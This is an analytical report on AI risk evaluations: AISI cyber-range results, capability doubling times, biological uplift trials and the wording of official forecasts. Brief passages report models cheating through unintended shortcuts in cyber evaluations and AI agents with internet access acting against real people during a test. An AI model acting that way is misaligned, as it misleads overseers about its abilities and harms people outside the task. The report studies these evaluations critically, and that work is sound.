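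AISI also expected that more computing would raise the scores. It gave each attempt at a range up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The average number of completed steps was still rising at that limit, which is decent evidence that a higher one would have helped. The curve could not show how much it would have helped, since progress might have stopped at 25 steps. In the summer, AISI found that raising the limits changes the models' measured ability and even, according to its summary, "how fast the frontier appears to move".

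The computing limit makes the April result an underestimate of the model's ability. The fourth qualifier lists missing defences, which had the opposite effect. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so the ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. AISI therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

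AISI's admission is honest but gives readers little idea of how likely the model would be to succeed against a well-defended network. It is consistent with a 5 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, which the British probability scale describes in different words. AISI had tested no such network, though, so it could reasonably say it had no basis for a number. In a July comparison of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, AISI again noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts.

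The April post uses a probability word in one forecast, calling it "likely" that more models with these abilities will be developed. On the British scale, "likely" means 55 to 75 percent, which is strangely low for something almost bound to happen. It happened within weeks, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. AISI was probably using "likely" in its everyday sense, which would have misled a reader who knows the official scale.

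### Repeat runs on one network

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. In December, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy. The last column below gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each result.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solutions | 95% interval |
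|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

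These intervals come from the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method. It is more cautious than the Wilson method and gives somewhat wider intervals. When a model succeeds in all *n* attempts, the lower end of the exact interval is the success rate *p* at which such a perfect record would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

*p*ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 12 this gives 0.735, or about 74 percent.

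In AISI's charts for The Last Ones, the shaded band around each model's average runs from its worst attempt to its best. This range tends to widen as testers add attempts, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow. A reader who mistook the band for a confidence interval would think that the results were least certain for the models tested most.

The number of successes doubled in a month, from three to six, but two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time by chance. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer version stronger, including the first completions of Cooling Tower, but the scores on The Last Ones were not enough to support that claim on their own. Equal scores are just as weak as evidence that two models are equally capable. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview both succeeded in three of ten attempts, which could easily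 happen if one had a true success rate of 15 percent and the other 50 percent.

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If the true success rate is 30 percent, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 83 percent of the time. At 7 percent, the bottom of the April interval, at least one of ten would succeed about half the time. These figures apply only where nobody is monitoring for attacks, because a failed attempt on a real network may alert somebody, while one in the cyber range only uses computing power.

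All the intervals in the table reflect only the variation between repeat runs on the same range. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts all targeted one simulated company, so they are a sample of one for estimating how many real companies it could break into. One success in a sample of one gives an interval from 2.5 to 100 percent. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a network chosen at random from those in use, and AISI designed this one.

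A model's results on one range are weak evidence of how it will do on other targets. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports lower success rates on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, and solved none in the top category. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty are an uncertain guide to which targets will stop a model.

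### The doubling time

AISI also estimates how fast the models are improving, using a separate set of shorter, self-contained tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of these tasks, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. A model's success rate generally falls as tasks get longer. Its cyber time horizon is the task length, in expert working time, at which that rate drops to a chosen level, usually 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes. AISI says this means the model would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks of that length, within 2.5 million tokens, if the tasks resemble those in the set.

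If horizons grow exponentially, they follow

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at eight months, which means growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That is a factor of 5.9 a year.

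In December 2025, AISI's parent department, DSIT, announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI can complete was "roughly doubling every eight months". The announcement kept the qualifiers "some" and "roughly", which is careful for government publicity, but it omitted the reliability level and the token limit. AISI describes its faster February estimate as internal, so for about three months the official public figure seems to have been much slower than the one AISI had calculated.

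AISI gave several reasons for doubting the 4.7-month doubling time. It had only a few models to fit the curve to, although leaving out any one of them kept the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model drives the trend. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI's figures for how long experts take are also uncertain. If every expert were twice as slow as AISI assumed, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same, but if AISI overestimated only the long tasks, for which it has the fewest timed experts, recent models would look too capable and the doubling time would be too short.

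Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The jump from 16 minutes to eight hours is a factor of 30, or nearly five doublings, which would take 23 months at the faster rate. Less than eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison is rough because it starts from a single model. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and also found Mythos Preview ahead of the trend since early 2025, by about seven months, and GPT-5.5 ahead by two to three months. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one.

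By then the measure had stopped working for the best models. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80 percent. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so if a model solves nearly everything, its rate never falls that far, and its horizon could be 15 hours or 1,500. AISI's charts therefore have very large upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lower end is also less certain than it looks. If a model solves six long tasks out of six, and those tasks are treated as a random sample, the exact confidence interval for its success rate is 54 to 100 percent. It might therefore fail at four in ten tasks of that length, and running the same six again would not narrow that range.

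AISI has been able to keep using time horizons partly because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, it wrote, success rates were so high that time horizons became impossible to calculate. The limit makes models comparable over time, but it also makes the published horizons understate what models can do, and recent models gain the most from a larger token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit.

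In the May post, AISI concluded that the length of tasks models can complete had a doubling time "on the order of months, not years". The Five Eyes agencies used much the same words a month later, but AISI was describing a quantity it had measured. AISI added that its evidence could not show how the pace would change, when AI would reach a given level of ability, or how well these skills would work against defended real-world systems.

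### Zero Energy

AISI had written in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for the model to find. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they got no hints. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

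GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. Counting that run as a failure would change the model's interval only slightly, from 72–100 percent to 62–100 percent. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

Most headlines reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in within five hours, but that was the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 in computing. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest time is a poor summary of a test because it can only fall as testers add runs. A company wondering whether its staff would notice an intruder in time could have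 most of a day to do so rather than one night if the attack took fifteen hours instead of five.

Some accounts also misdescribed what AISI had tested. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* calls Zero Energy a simulation of a "weakly defended" network, which was AISI's description of The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says the results show that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They may well be, but the comparison combines results from two different ranges, since the three models whose results AISI published all came from OpenAI and AISI said it expected to test other companies' models later.

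The qualifiers in December were longer and more specific than in April. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not apply to the public versions. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One group of Windows security features was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked recent updates. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in a real company. AISI also did not measure how much the models help human attackers.

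Some of these differences may make the test harder than a real attack. Old, forgotten equipment usually helps an intruder, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. AISI also ran all the tests with the internet off. In August it had reported that AI agents with internet access acted against real people during a cyber test. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and at the start of October *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that most testing could resume under tighter controls. Keeping the tests offline is a sensible precaution, but a real attacker could let a model look things up, which is another reason to think the scores are too low.

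One departure from reality was accidental, because a misconfiguration in the range gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details. The models began "from a position of assumed compromise", as AISI put it, which is roughly the position of an attacker who has already broken into the network. Mathur notes that it is easy to miss the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it.

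The result is still useful despite the error. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded, so the gap between the models is real. Many attacks on companies also start inside the network, with a stolen password. But AISI could not learn whether the Astra models could have got in from outside. The confidence interval does not reflect this limitation, because all 12 runs contained the same mistake. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside.

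Mistakes like this matter especially for lower bounds. Weak tools and small budgets can only hide ability, so they don't undermine a claim that a model is "at least" this capable, but a success that came more easily than the testers realised can. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model succeeds by a shortcut that the testers meant to rule out, its score can overstate the skill they wanted to measure, and someone has to read the records of each run to find out. For Zero Energy, AISI found the fault and published it alongside the results.

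AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" level for cyber ability in its safety framework. One of the two ways a model can reach that level is to devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy fits this description well, except that its attack begins inside the network and so is arguably not complete. "Support" therefore seems the right word, since "confirm" would have been too strong.

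### A prediction that failed

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

This forecast was better formed than most of the NCSC's because it named an event and a deadline, so anyone can see that it failed. But Engadget reports no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a mild misjudgement or a bad one. The Brier penalty would be 0.36 if AISI had been 60 percent sure that the range would hold and 0.90 if it had been 95 percent sure. It would also help to know when AISI made the prediction. A forecast from early summer had to allow for half a year of new models, while by October GPT-6 Astra was already out and AISI could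 have tried it.

Because of the misconfiguration, the models solved an easier range than the one the prediction was about. With the intended starting point, the prediction might have held into 2027. As far as the press reports show, AISI has not used this to excuse the failed prediction, and de Zoete's comment reads like a plain admission that the models were better than expected.

This missed forecast fits a pattern, which is stronger evidence about AISI's forecasting than a single miss. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to under five, and the next two models beat both figures. AISI said it had continually raised its forecasts during 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should revise upwards about as often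 as downwards, because they should already have made any revision that others could predict. A run of upward revisions suggests that each was too small, though it could also be bad luck, since all of these forecasts depend on the same few companies and the same burst of progress. Even so, readers would have reason to expect progress to be faster than AISI's next forecast.

### "Likely" and "perhaps likely"

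On the day the results came out, AISI and the NCSC gave seemingly opposite warnings about how to read them. AISI stressed that it had measured a minimum of the models' capabilities. New behaviour, such as models forming hypotheses and building their own tools, led it to believe "that their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared", Engadget reports. In the NCSC's companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh warned that the same result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and that it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

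The two statements are compatible because a model can be more capable than its score suggests and still fail against a network that people are monitoring. AISI was writing about the models, and it had strong reasons to expect more from them than the tests showed. When a model solves a test every time, the result cannot show how much harder a test it could have solved, and AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. Haigh was writing about organisations, which have security teams that the range lacked.

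Both statements are also weaker than they look. If "likely" had its official meaning, AISI would be allowing a 25 to 45 percent chance that Zero Energy revealed everything the models could do, which is hard to believe. Haigh ruled out only an extreme claim. Even someone who thought that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into nine hardened organisations out of ten could agree that the test did not prove it can reliably break into any of them. His other point, about security teams, is more informative because it identifies a condition that AISI did not test.

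Haigh went a little further on real networks. According to Help Net Security, Haigh said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some British company networks, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. "Perhaps likely" is not on the British scale that the NCSC uses in its formal forecasts, where "likely" begins at about 55 percent. Adding "perhaps" might lower the probability to 50 percent, or it might mean that Haigh was unsure whether "likely" was the right word, which would express low confidence rather than a lower probability. Sherman Kent's ban on adjectives before "possible" would have prevented a similar ambiguity.

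The event is even vaguer than the probability, since "some share" of networks could be a third or one in ten thousand. Taken literally, the claim is close to certain. AISI had found in April that a weaker model could attack small, badly defended systems once it had access, and Britain surely has a few networks of that kind. Haigh presumably meant a share large enough to worry about. Even a very wide range for that share would have been more useful to companies than any adverb, but the NCSC could not have taken one from Zero Energy.

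Haigh was much firmer about the models. *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (Anews, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "no doubt" that solving the challenge represented a shift in their offensive abilities. The difference in confidence makes sense because AISI had watched one generation of models fail at a task and the next succeed every time, whereas nobody had run the models against a sample of British companies. News reports mostly lost these degrees of confidence. Anews reported the NCSC as warning that models "could potentially breach" some networks, and Engadget that a portion of them "could be compromised", but neither phrase indicates how likely this is.

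In his post, Haigh also forecast that abilities comparable to Astra's would "likely" become available in open models during 2027, a standard term for a probability of 55 to 75 percent. He based this on AISI's finding that open-weight models were four to six months behind the frontier. GPT-6 Astra came out around September 2026, so with that lag an open equivalent would arrive between January and March 2027, at least nine months before the end of the forecast period. If the lag holds, 55 to 75 percent looks too low. But it may not hold. The Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American ones when AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it in July, and AISI cautioned that month that its measurements were "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

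## Biological and chemical risk that cannot be ruled out

AISI can let a model attack a simulated company and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can run an equivalent test for biological or chemical weapons. Treaties and national security laws restrict such experiments, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Testers instead use written questions and harmless tasks that require similar skills, and must judge how much the results reveal about weapons. AISI published its findings in December 2025. Two months later, a panel of independent experts published a government-commissioned review of the wider research.

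### Experts and novices in AISI's tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. AISI compared models with human experts on over 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry. It concluded that models had "far surpassed PhD-level experts on some domain-specific expertise", beating them by up to 60 percent. AISI omits the word "some" from its list of milestones, where it says that models outperform such experts on open-ended questions, on writing protocols (instructions for experiments) and on "lab-based troubleshooting". In the troubleshooting test, models answered questions about laboratory problems but did no laboratory work.

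The 60 percent is relative to the experts' own score. In biology that was only 38 percent, so the best model scored about 61 percent. On troubleshooting, the experts scored 44 percent and the best models just over 80. Sampling error cannot explain such gaps. With 280 questions, the standard error of a model's score is at most three percentage points, and the gap in biology is 23. (AISI's error bars show one standard error in each direction, which makes them about half as wide as a 95 percent confidence interval.)

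The comparison itself is open to more doubt. AISI's "PhD-level" group included professionals it considered equivalent, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may have little laboratory experience. AI models graded the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says it is still working on ways to check such graders. If the graders prefer answers in a model's style, the measured gap is too large, and the error bars would not reflect this bias.

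AISI also tested people with no scientific background. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the difference in success rates between the groups depends on how often the internet group succeeded, which AISI did not report.

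| Success rate with the internet only | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Increase in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 times |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this as "almost five times more likely", which would be right only if the internet group almost always failed. The article also says that AISI tested the ability in a real laboratory, but AISI scored written protocols and then tried a selection of protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring.

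AISI wrote that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". (A wet lab is one where people handle biological or chemical materials, and an LLM is a large language model.) This statement includes no numbers or comparison, and it would be true even if just as many novices succeeded without AI. AISI added that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but the most motivated novices may have both used the model more and worked harder on the tasks.

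AISI included general caveats but no confidence ratings. It wrote that the findings "should not be read as a forecast", that good results in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, and that it may have underestimated what the models can do. It planned to publish regular editions, but in October 2026 its website still featured the first one. Officials have probably seen newer results, because AISI's chemistry and biology team says in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that it shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

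### The international panel's wording

World leaders asked for an international scientific review of AI at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views.

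The panel agrees with AISI on written tests. It reports that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks, and that in one study a model did better than 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. It warns of "substantial uncertainty" about what this means in practice, because an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. Its evidence on novices is mixed. A study by Anthropic found that AI gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few and possibly unrepresentative participants, and the models they tested soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the newest evidence "suggest[s]" AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

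The panel's best-known statement on this risk is that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests had not ruled out a biological or chemical danger. The panel described that danger in several ways, once in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and repeatedly in the 2026 edition.

| Where | What the companies could not rule out |
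|---|---|
| Update of November 2025 | That someone could misuse the models to help create biological weapons |
| 2026, list of key developments | That the models could "meaningfully help novices" develop such weapons |
| 2026, executive summary | That the models "could assist novices" in developing them |
| 2026, introduction | The same, except that the companies could not "confidently" rule it out |

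The word "meaningfully" sets a minimum amount of help, although the panel does not say how much. Without it, a model that saves a novice an afternoon of searching would count. The November version does not mention novices, so it also covers help for a trained virologist, who needs less of it. The panel's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, uses the version with "meaningfully". That wording is more careful than much of the NCSC's publicity about cyber attacks.

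The companies also had different reasons. According to the panel, OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached its danger threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. At Google DeepMind, a model had set off an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk. The summary's phrase "could not rule out" covers both this positive sign of danger and Anthropic's uncertainty about tests that nobody had yet run, so readers cannot tell which is meant.

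The panel sets out no fixed scale of probability or confidence in its introduction or its chapter on biological and chemical risks. It uses ordinary language instead. For example, it reports that "some experts" think AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier", and it judges that better biosecurity can "probably" reduce biological risks "at least partially". Each chapter on a risk has a section on evidence gaps. In the one on biology, the panel explains that thorough studies are rare, expensive and legally difficult, that companies withhold some results, and that existing tests could underestimate or overestimate the risk. The panel also reports that experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills, but it does not say how many take each side, so a reader cannot tell whether experts are evenly split or only a few dissent.

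### A trial with 153 novices

The panel mentioned one larger, still unpublished study of novices, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This was very probably the trial published two weeks later as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), since the forum was one of its funders.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI models. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. The staff who assessed the results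 did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

Four people with AI finished (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect. At its upper end, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 percent.

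The trial was so inconclusive because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula, a 90 percent chance would require around 450 people in each group.

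The result is still some evidence against a large effect. With nine successes in total, a split of four to five is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally plausible should now put about 70 percent on no difference and 30 percent on a doubling.

Other results favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86 percent that the effect is positive. This analysis uses far more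 of the data than the registered outcome does, but it deserves less weight because the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

Hong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This is too strong for the main outcome, because the interval allows for more than a doubling. Active Site, which ran the trial, gave a better description in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, where it reported no significant advantage but a "positive trend".

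These results are compatible with AISI's much larger figure for protocols, because writing a good plan is different from carrying it out. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. The trial casts doubt on AISI's remark that heavier users succeeded more often, since Hong and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and success in the cell task, although their interval is wide here too.

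The trial cannot settle the question for later models. The researchers added the last model, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the trial ended, and the paper followed six months later. If the participants failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, a better model might not have helped them much. But the models often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and later models may get these right. A single generation can make a big difference. In AISI's cyber tests, one generation of OpenAI models never solved a range that the next solved every time. People are also getting better at using AI. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst case. But they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could build a weapon.

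### Reasoning from "cannot rule out"

Hong's data can answer two different questions. One is whether AI helps at all. To show that it does, the whole confidence interval must lie above 1. The other is whether any help is small enough to accept. If *M* is the largest acceptable increase and *U* is the upper end of the interval, a tester can rule out a dangerous effect only if

*U* < *M*.

Suppose a regulator decides that a doubling would be dangerous, so *M* is 2. The interval for the main outcome includes both 1 and 2, so a company could truthfully announce that its tests found no significant uplift, and the regulator could truthfully reply that the tests did not rule out a dangerous one. The data do not show that the model is safe or that it is dangerous, but they do make a tripling unlikely. "Could not rule out a doubling, but could rule out a tripling" would be more informative than the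 usual phrase, which does not specify *M*.

The phrase "cannot be ruled out" doesn't specify a probability. Someone could use it whether they put the chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon at 2 percent or 90 percent. The phrase also doesn't distinguish the ability to help from an actual attack, which would also require someone who wants to carry it out, the materials and a good deal of luck. An even chance that a model "could assist" might therefore correspond to a very small chance of an attack.

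The case for acting anyway is that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a large expense. Precautions are worth their cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of an AI-assisted attack, *r* is the share of that chance the precautions remove, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If an attack would cost £1 trillion and the lab reduced its probability by a tenth, the money would be well spent as long as the chance of an attack was above 0.1 percent. These figures for loss and effectiveness are invented, and the lab is also meant to speed up medical research, but the example shows how low the threshold can be. On the British probability scale, 0.1 percent and 4 percent are both a "remote chance", so even the official terms would not be precise enough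 for this decision.

Waiting for better evidence also carries risk, because companies release new models faster than anyone can complete a large trial. Governments that act early may choose measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, seems to reason in a similar way. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that in October 2026 he described AI-enabled bioweapons as "not yet realised" but as the misuse to which he would "attach greatest weight". "Weight" could refer to how likely such an attack is or to how many people it would kill. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre will produce assessments from all available sources. Those assessments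 could state the likelihood of an attack and its potential death toll separately.

The main objection to acting on "cannot rule out" is that almost anything satisfies it. No one has ruled out that a search engine or a university textbook could help a novice, and no test of a practical size could. If all 77 people in Hong's AI group had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 3.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that it was below one in 10,000, the researchers would have needed about 30,000 participants and no successes. A company that can never rule out the risk has little reason to run better tests. Once the phrase applies to every new model, governments also can't use it to tell when the danger has increased.

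Precautions can also do harm, because much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and medicines, and a filter that blocks one use may block the other. The statement that a risk "cannot be ruled out" is therefore a reasonable basis for low-burden measures that a company can later reverse, such as filters on a model it hosts itself. It also gives some reason for caution before a company releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. For burdensome or permanent restrictions on research, a government needs at least a rough estimate of how much the model helps an attacker and how likely an attack is.

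### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, describes uncertain research more formally. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into a confidence level, from very low to very high, which it explicitly says is not a probability. Where it can also estimate a probability, it uses a separate scale, whose main terms are as follows.

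| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale would suit the AI panel well, because the panel already describes evidence and agreement but doesn't grade them. The claim that models outscore experts on written biology tests would probably get high confidence, because several groups have found this using different questions. The claim that mid-2025 models help novices in the laboratory would get low confidence, or medium at best, because the largest trial was inconclusive. Readers could then see that the two claims, which often appear side by side, have very different support. To grade agreement, the writers would also have to say whether "some experts" means a few or half.

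Some readers would take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", which could be a dangerous mistake in this field. The AI panel would need the same rule as the IPCC, which tells its authors to reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and to explain why they include them.

The IPCC's likelihood scale would be much less useful to the AI panel. IPCC authors normally give a probability only when their confidence is high, and they can often base it on long records and many runs of climate models. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so under the same rule the AI panel would give no probability for most of its claims about weapons, which would be more honest than inventing one. The IPCC's terms would also add to the confusion between official scales, because its "likely" means 66 to 100 percent, while the British "likely" stops at about 75.

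Neither scale accounts for how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date. A temperature record from 1990 is still valid and becomes more useful as the series grows, so confidence in a climate finding tends to increase over the roughly seven years between the IPCC's major reports. A trial of AI models loses much of its relevance within months. Evidence that is robust for the models of August 2025 is limited for those of December 2026, even if nobody has found a mistake in it. The AI panel has published updates between editions, which helps, and unlike the IPCC's writers, its writers do not need governments to approve their summary line by line. They would also have to attach a date and a set of models to every rating. "Low confidence that models released by August 2025 help novices in the laboratory" could stand until someone runs a better trial of those models, but the same rating for "frontier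 models" would need a new review after every major release.

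## American and British estimates of how far Chinese models lag

The NCSC based its forecast for open models in 2027 on an estimate of how many months they trail the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so people also use such estimates to judge America's lead over China. In an official American estimate published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, lagged behind the frontier "by about 8 months".

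CAISI's earlier assessments were vaguer. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The full findings were more mixed, with similar results on science questions and only a slight American lead in mathematics, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. That November CAISI wrote that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, "still lags behind leading U.S. models". That description would fit a model three months behind or one two years behind. A figure in months is an improvement because it is specific enough for others to dispute.

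### How answers become a score

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))).

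CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. This method lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests.

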